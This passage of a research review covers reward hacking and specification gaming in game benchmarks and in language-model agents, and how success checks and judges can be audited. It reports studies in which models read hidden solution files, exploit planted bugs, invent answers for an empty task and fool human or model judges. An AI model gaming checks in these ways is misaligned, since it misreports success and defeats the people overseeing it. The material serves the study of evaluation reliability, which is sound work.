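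More varied training levels helped in both games, where better checks or weights would not have. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun result and found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level later found them anywhere. Crafter's random worlds offer some similar protection, but only for the features its generator varies.

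### Language models in the gridworlds

The agents so far knew nothing about the world before training, apart from the small language model. In 2017, DeepMind researchers designed AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine tiny test worlds for such agents. In one, a box blocks the way to a goal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that pushing the box straight ahead gets it stuck in a corner and earns 45 on the visible reward but 35 on the true one, while a detour that pushes it sideways earns 43 on both.

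Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text. They tested four large language models without further training, then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) on the visible reward. They conclude that language models game specifications even without training for the task and, on stronger evidence, that reinforcement learning makes the problem worse.

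One experiment uses a grid world with a forbidden shortcut, where the visible reward includes the penalty for taking the shortcut only if a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the true one. However, the prompt showed the models only the grid and the available actions, not the rules, and they took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. The models therefore seem more likely to have been unaware of the rule than to have exploited the supervisor's absence.

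Another world, Boat Race, is a small version of CoastRunners. The boat earns a reward for entering tiles marked with an arrow in the right direction, and it can step back and forth over one such tile instead of going round the track. GPT-5-mini did this but earned a visible reward of only 9.4. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps and earned a visible reward of 24.1 and a true reward of 48.4. GPT-5-mini was hardly gaming the reward, since it earned less than half the visible reward that Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned by driving laps.

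Reinforcement learning produced a clearer case, in which the trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters both stepped back and forth for a visible reward of about 22 while their true reward stayed near zero. Unlike the loop in CoastRunners, this one still earned no more reward than laps. The models found the loop and training reinforced it before they had tried a full lap, and raising the reward for a lap would not help a model that never drives one.

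Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' competence at the start. A language model can read the grid and head for the nearest reward at once, so it never wanders enough to find anything better. They tried several remedies:

- A training method that assigns credit to single steps made no difference.
- Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut.
- Showing the model more of its own past moves didn't help.
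- A bonus for random choices had almost no effect when it was small, and the output became incoherent when it was ten times larger.

The paper's claim that training fails to improve the true reward is too strong for the larger models. In the environment with the supervisor, untrained models scored near the bottom on both rewards. After training, two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs reached about 25 on the visible reward and 10 on the true reward. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, although its training stopped early for lack of money. The true reward rose considerably in these runs, though it remained about 15 points below the visible reward.

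An agent can also earn a high true reward by accident. One world contains a tile that may shut the agent down, and safe behaviour means not interfering with it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent true reward of 41.3 in this world, but its reasoning misidentified the tile as an object to collect and interpreted the shutdown as a successful pickup.

### How often language models take a planted shortcut

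Two studies from May 2026 measure how often language models cheat when they get the chance. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adapts text games such as Wordle and Battleship by giving the player access to simulated files. Depending on the game, the researchers planted the solution, buggy source code, or the opponent's private instructions. Because they know exactly what they planted, a program can record each use of it, and no human or language model has to judge the episode.

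Twelve models cheated in an average of 17.2% of runs across three games. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate (8.5%) and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest (28.5%). Models used the planted bugs most often, in 34.8% of runs, and tampered with the opponent's instructions in only 3.8%. How often a model cheated in one way did not predict how often it cheated in another. For example, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but read the hidden solution in 10%. Each of these figures is based on a few dozen runs at most.

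Roth and colleagues then varied the conditions for five of the models. Most cheated more as the game got harder, for example when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six. They cheated less when the solution was harder to find. An explicit ban reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and threats about losing had little effect. In runs of ten Wordle games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

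What counts as cheating here is debatable, because the standard prompt told the models that they had access to the files and did not forbid reading them. Opening the solution file counts as cheating even if the model does nothing with it, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open it out of curiosity. But in some of the reasoning they print, models call their own plan a cheat before carrying it out.

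The second study, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, uses eight settings, most modelled on office work or programming. In one, a model has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The check tests only whether every task has an answer in the right format, so a model can pass by inventing an answer and not mentioning the empty file. This games the specification in much the same way as a Crafter agent that gets credit for a nap.

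Every model gamed the reward at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least, though newer models have since replaced all three. To look for a cause, the researchers compared four open models with versions of the same models that had additional training in reasoning, mainly by reinforcement learning. The further-trained version gamed more in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others, which fits the training, since much of it was in programming and mathematics.

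These pairs of models are good evidence that something in reasoning training increases gaming, but they don't isolate it, because the companies that trained them may have changed other things too. Some of the earlier models were too weak to make progress in the more complicated settings, so they could not have gamed them. Part of the increase therefore reflects greater ability rather than greater willingness to game. Giving the same model more time to reason raised the rate of gaming only slightly.

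Telling models in the prompt to skip a task they could not do greatly reduced gaming in some of them. In the setting with the empty file, the gaming rate fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for the others. The instruction worked less well in the programming settings. Prohibiting the specific exploit also reduced gaming for nearly all models, but the designer has to know the exploit beforehand.

### From planted gaps to unplanned ones

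The rates in these studies are weak evidence of how often agents will exploit a gap that nobody planned. Two of the five models in Roth and colleagues' study read the Wordle solution in every run when the prompt told them where it was, and in none when they had to look for it. An experimenter can get almost any rate by choosing how well to hide the shortcut, but nobody makes that choice for an accidental bug in a benchmark.

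The conditions that encourage gaming probably carry over better. The phantom crafting tables and the hallucinated Oracle suggested that an agent exploits a gap if it is able to and can't already earn more by doing the task properly. Roth and colleagues varied both factors, and their results fit this pattern. The sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found fit too, since their larger networks could do things the smaller ones could not.

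The effect of earlier practice may depend on what the agent was already good at. Extra practice protected one version of VPT from the recipe-book glitch. It had practised the proper way to make a table, which leads to all the later rewards. But Çağatan and Zhao think that competence led their language models into the shortcut. Those models were good at reaching the nearest reward, which is the trap in the gridworlds.

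Unlike case reports, the experiments can also show how often a faulty reward does no damage. According to a theorem by Skalse and colleagues, nearly every proxy ranks some pair of policies wrongly. Yet larger networks did no harm under four of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tested. The researchers chose these proxies, so the fraction can't be generalized to other benchmarks, but it shows that a theoretical flaw in a reward need not matter in practice.

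Experiments with a planned gap between reward and goal sometimes reveal an unplanned one. Pan and colleagues rewarded Riverraid agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. The planned gap proved harmless, because a plane that survives also passes checkpoints and scores. But some agents found a simulator bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level, where it can survive indefinitely without passing checkpoints or scoring.

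In one of the text gridworlds where the visible and true rewards are identical, the agent loses a point per step and has to reach a goal on an island. Most of the trained models learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode and stops the loss of points. They seem to have mistaken the water for the goal, and dying quickly lost them fewer points than a long, fruitless search.

None of these experiments deliberately introduces a gap between reward and goal into the success checks of an achievement list like Crafter's, though this would be easy to do. A researcher could train agents of different sizes on the existing check, record whether the character was in a shelter each time it woke up, and see whether the share of sheltered nights rises or falls as the agents get better at everything else.

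## Other ways to judge success, and how they have done

A few lines of code can check whether a player holds a diamond, but nobody knows how to write such a short check for whether a house suits the village around it. To judge tasks like building that house, researchers have used people, statistics from human games, and trained models.

### Minecraft tasks with human judges

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) proposed a Minecraft contest without a reward function. The four tasks were to find a cave; to make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it; to build a pen beside a village house and lure two animals into it; and to build a house in the style of a village without damaging the village. Each task came with a one-paragraph description in English and recordings of people doing it.

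A judge watched videos of two agents attempting a task in the same world and chose the better one, or called a draw. TrueSkill, a rating system, turned these comparisons into scores. It keeps an estimate of each agent's skill, along with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, and updates both after each comparison. To combine the tasks, the organisers rescaled each rating x:

rescaled score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

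Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings on that task. Without the floor of 1, trivial differences could decide the contest if every agent failed a task in much the same way, because σ would be tiny. A team's final score is its average over the four tasks.

The table shows some results of the second contest, held in 2022, which Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*. The organisers trained the baseline agent to imitate the recordings.

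| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

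No agent came close to the human players on any task. Judges also answered narrower questions, such as which player chose a better place for the waterfall. GoUp made waterfalls at a rate fairly close to the human players', but was worse at choosing a location and taking a good picture. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) point out in *BEDD* that a yes-or-no check for a waterfall would have missed this.

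GoUp built its houses with fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors. The rules allowed this, and a judge who sees only the video has no reason to object. But the organisers wanted to promote learning from human feedback, and they concede that there is usually a way to rank high in such contests without following the intent. A team called KAIROS did follow it and came ninth, just below the baseline, but received a research prize. Human judging brought the check closer to the task, but a high ranking still did not require the kind of learning the contest was meant to promote.

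### How far to trust the judges

The contests' main results show only indirectly how often judges agreed. Judges called 80% of comparisons draws in 2021 and between 28% and 44% in 2022, depending on the task, but the organisers had also switched from a small group of contractors to Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. A draw doesn't necessarily mean the judge was unsure, since two agents that wander aimlessly are equally bad. The 2022 organisers also chose pairs to reduce uncertainty in the ratings, so judges probably saw many close contests.

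Judges easily separated people from agents, but their ratings were less reliable for ranking closely matched teams. The top three teams in 2021 scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) write in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that a second round of judging might well have reordered them. Their figures support this, since a typical rating had a standard deviation of about 0.7 on each task. Averaging four tasks reduces that to about 0.35 if the errors are independent, which is still nearly three times the gap between first and third place.

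Human judging still left the problem of how to weight the tasks. The 2021 winner, also called KAIROS, scored 2.81 on the waterfall task but slightly below zero on the cave and house tasks. Its average was 0.67, and the waterfall task alone contributed 0.70 to it.

Judging is also expensive. The 2021 proposal put the expected cost at about $100 per submission. In 2022, according to *BEDD*, 65 workers spent 273 hours on 3,049 usable comparisons, and the organisers spent $14,849, just under $5 per comparison or about $870 for each of the 17 players, including the human experts and the random agent. The organisers discarded another 417 answers, 12% of the total, for faults such as copied or irrelevant justifications, although the workers had passed a Minecraft quiz and had an approval rate of at least 99% on earlier jobs.

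### A robot hand in front of the camera

In these contests, people judged agents after training. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an earlier project that used human judgement as the training signal. A person watched two short clips of an agent and picked the one closer to the goal. The algorithm fitted a reward function to these choices, trained the agent on that function, and requested more comparisons where it was least certain.

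This method can also take less human time than coding a reward. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand, and the resulting flip was less elegant.

Another robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people judging had a single view and could not tell how far away the hand was. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. Because the project tested its robots in simulation, code could presumably have checked whether the fingers touched the object.

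BASALT gives little evidence about how reliable human judges are when agents learn to please them. None of the top teams in 2021 used live human feedback, so their agents could not learn what pleased a judge. The organisers knew that judges might give too much weight to unimportant features. They accepted this for the contest, where teams were supposed to aim at the judges' opinion, but noted that real applications would require checking that this opinion reflects real value.

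*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) also reports that people gave feedback on only about 0.1% of the agents' interactions, while the fitted reward function judged the rest.

### Progress measured against human games

*BALROG*, which tests language models on six games, replaced NetHack's in-game score with an estimate of progress based on human play. The idea is to value each stage of the game by what happened to the people who reached it:

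value of a stage = games that reached it and ended in a win / games that reached it

According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the measure uses the highest dungeon level (1 to 50) and the highest experience level (1 to 30) that the model reached. Reaching a stage is worth the percentage of human games that ended in a win after reaching it. To use invented numbers, if 10,000 human games reached a stage and 200 of them ended in a win, reaching that stage is worth 2%. A win is worth 100%.

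This has two advantages over the score. Killing more monsters on the first dungeon level adds nothing unless the character gains an experience level, of which there are only 30. The designers also don't have to decide how many points a dungeon level is worth, because that is determined from human games.

The drawback is that nearly all early stages are worth almost nothing, so even the best model of 2024 averaged less than 2%. A measure that accurately reflects how far an agent is from winning barely distinguishes between two agents that are both very far from it. The steep rewards in the Minecraft diamond task have the same effect.

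GPT-6 Astra's win in September 2026 would have counted as 100%, but its two earlier attempts would have lowered its average. Its result is not directly comparable with those of the 2024 models, because Astra played through its own software, while the 2024 models received a standard prompt with their last 16 observations and chose one action at a time.

An agent could probably game this measure by diving. In one run, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 dug straight down to the eleventh dungeon level with a beginner's character. Most people who get that deep have first spent a long time building up their character, which gives them a better chance of winning. The credit a dive earns depends on how the measure combines dungeon level and experience level. If it used the higher of the two, the character's low experience level would not matter, and an agent trained on the measure would have good reason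 to dig.

A finer estimate could account for health and equipment, but it would need human games in which a weak character reached a deep level. Those are presumably rare because few people play that way. A simpler protection is to keep the measure out of training and use it only to report progress, as in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*.

### Models as judges

A trained model that could recognise success from video would combine the flexibility of a human judge with the speed of code. MineDojo, a 2022 project, collected Minecraft videos from the internet and produced MineCLIP, a model that measures how well a clip matches a sentence. Researchers can use that measure as a reward or a success check.

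Park and colleagues built a similar model for Crafter and give the details. One neural network turns a six-frame clip into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a caption. Their similarity is s(clip, caption). Training takes a batch of clips with their captions and, for each clip, increases

exp(s(clip, its own caption)) / Σ exp(s(clip, each caption in the batch))

The fraction is large when the clip resembles its own caption more than the others. This trains the model to recognise what a clip is about, which is different from recognising that a task is complete. For example, the first BASALT baseline learned to walk up to waterfalls but typically didn't make any, and a model trained this way might well score it highly on "make a waterfall".

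The Crafter model has another limitation. Crafter lacks a supply of human videos with commentary, so Park and colleagues wrote 15 rules that detect events in the game and generate captions for them. A language model then reworded the captions. A judge trained on this data learns from coded checks, including any mistakes in them. (Park and colleagues use the model to help agents follow instructions, not to judge success.)

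Measured error rates for such judges on whole game episodes are hard to find, and even a low error rate can be misleading. One 2021 BASALT team, NotYourRL, trained a reward model that picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. Training an agent on it brought no visible improvement, so the team left that agent out of its entry. To save time, the team had labelled the clips automatically, preferring human clips to agent clips, agent clips to random ones, and later moments to earlier ones, so the model may just have learned what human play looks like.

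Success rates are especially hard to measure with an imperfect judge when the achievement is rare. Suppose a model used as a judge accepts 90% of real successes and wrongly accepts 5% of failures (both rates are invented), and an agent finds a diamond in 0.4% of episodes, as DreamerV3 did at the end of its training. Over 10,000 episodes, the judge accepts 36 of the 40 real successes and 498 of the 9,960 failures. The measured success rate is 5.3% instead of 0.4%, and 93% of the accepted episodes are failures.

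In principle, researchers can correct for this. If r is the reported rate, t the share of real successes that the judge accepts and f the share of failures that it accepts, then

true success rate = (r − f) / (t − f)

This gives back 0.4%. But if the researchers took f to be 4% instead of 5%, they would calculate 1.6%, four times the correct figure. The rates also have to stay constant as the agent learns, but training against the judge rewards the agent for making f larger.

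Dharna and colleagues describe several cases in which optimisation did exploit a learned judge, none of them in a game. In one, a language model generated Python puzzles and a second model labelled the skills each one required. The aim was to fill an archive with puzzles for many combinations of skills. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the generator began adding comments at the top of simple scripts that described the scripts as requiring advanced skills. The labeller copied these descriptions, and the archive filled up with mislabelled puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeller only the code. The same precaution would make sense for a model that judges game logs, since the logs can include an agent's own notes about what it has achieved.

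In a second case, researchers searched for prompts that make language models give unsafe answers. A classifier scored each answer, and the search kept the prompts whose answers scored highest. Some of these prompts had no effect on the target model but caused the classifier to label safe answers as unsafe. The researchers replaced the score with a judge that compared two candidates at a time, which was harder to exploit. In a third case, OpenAI trained a language model for too long to maximize its score from a model of positive sentiment, and the language model steered every story towards a wedding party.

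These accounts don't include failure rates, and collections of surprising stories over-represent failures. But they show that a learned judge can fail in ways that are harder to repair than a faulty line of code. The NetHack check needed one extra condition, whereas nobody could add a comparable condition to the sentiment model, because its tendency to score weddings highly was spread across its weights.

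A middle way, used in SCALAR, is to have a language model write the check and ordinary code run it. People can read such a check, and it returns the same result every time.

### Looking for faults in a check

Whatever the judge is, researchers can audit it, and the simplest audit is to watch some of the episodes that it recorded as successes. If a share f of them are false, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all genuine is

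(1 − f)ⁿ

When almost every success is false, as with the hallucinated Oracle, watching one or two successful episodes is enough to find a false one. If 5% of successes are false, a researcher has to watch 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing a false one, and if 1% are false, 299. These figures assume that the viewer recognises a false success on sight, which the people watching the robot hand failed to do.

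Sorting the episodes by length and looking at the extremes takes less work. Milani and colleagues did this with the 13,128 human demonstrations described in *BEDD*. Their summary counts a demonstration as successful if the player ended the episode by hand, rather than dying or running out of time. Sorting turned up a cave search that counted as a success even though it ended in under two seconds, probably through a misclick. It also turned up 67 episodes that counted as failures because the player found a cave but carried on exploring. These make up about one in six of the recorded failures at finding a cave. So even a project built to avoid coded success checks had a faulty one in its summary statistics. Sorting would not reveal a false success of ordinary length.

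*BEDD* also recommends checking how a random agent scores on each question. The agent should do badly on everything except avoiding harm to the village, which requires no skill. In Crafter, this test singles out "wake up". The test can't reveal exploits that take skill, such as the hallucinated Oracle.

Reporting each achievement separately helps to locate weaknesses that a single score would not show. On the cave task, GoUp searched sensible places but often failed to find a cave, which suggests that its cave detector was at fault. Separate scores can also help to reveal faults in the scoring setup. All the Gemini models scored zero on *BALROG*'s text adventures because Google's service had flagged harmless prompts as unsafe, and these zeros lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's average over all the games.

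The game's internal events provide a second measurement. MineRL's recordings include inventories, item collection and crafting actions, so a researcher could look for crafting tables that appeared in an inventory without a crafting action. In Crafter, one of Park and colleagues' caption rules detects when a character places a stone to build a shelter. That rule could help count how many recorded awakenings took place in a shelter.

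The most demanding audit is to train a strong agent against the check before releasing the check. Dharna and colleagues describe OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, in which two teams of agents competed in a simulated playground. The playground had no outer boundary at first, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The designers added outer walls and a penalty for leaving. Later, the hiders found an angle at which they could push ramps out through the walls, and the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. Training exposed faults that the designers had missed, but fixing one did not guarantee that no others remained.

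Nobody seems to have measured what share of faults each of these audits catches. The nearest figures, such as the 417 discarded answers, cover only what an audit found, not what it missed. An experiment could measure this share by planting known faults in a benchmark, as Roth and colleagues did with their text games, and giving several teams the same number of hours to find them with different methods.

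### What coded checks do better

Coded checks remain the standard for good reasons, including the number of episodes to be judged. Naderi and colleagues analysed 10,000 episodes of a single Craftax-Classic agent. At the price of a BASALT comparison, one human verdict on each episode would cost about $49,000. Code checks all 22 achievements at every step for almost nothing, and it returns the same result if someone repeats the test.

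Scoring by code also gives researchers quick feedback while they develop an agent. The 2021 BASALT contest attracted 271 submissions, compared with 1,190 for its sister contest, the diamond task. Shah and colleagues suspect that one reason was the lack of a reward function, which made it hard for teams to know whether a change had helped. A public leaderboard with volunteer judges was meant to provide that feedback, but it collected too few comparisons, and the final ranking was completely different from the leaderboard's. For 2022 the organisers added an introductory task with coded rewards, the diamond shovel. Submissions rose to 504, which the organisers attribute partly to the new task.

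Human judging also makes it harder to compare results across years. A TrueSkill rating describes an agent only in relation to the others in the same contest, so GoUp's 0.73 in 2022 doesn't mean it was better than KAIROS, which scored 0.67 in 2021. *BEDD* partly solves this by publishing the 2022 videos and comparisons, so a new agent can compete against the same 17 players, although someone still has to pay judges to watch it.

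Code alone does not guarantee comparability. Milani and colleagues note that many methods have been claimed to solve the MineRL diamond task, but that they often gave the agent the full game state instead of the screen image, restricted its actions to useful ones, or simplified the game itself. A diamond counts the same in all of these versions, even though some are much easier than the original task.
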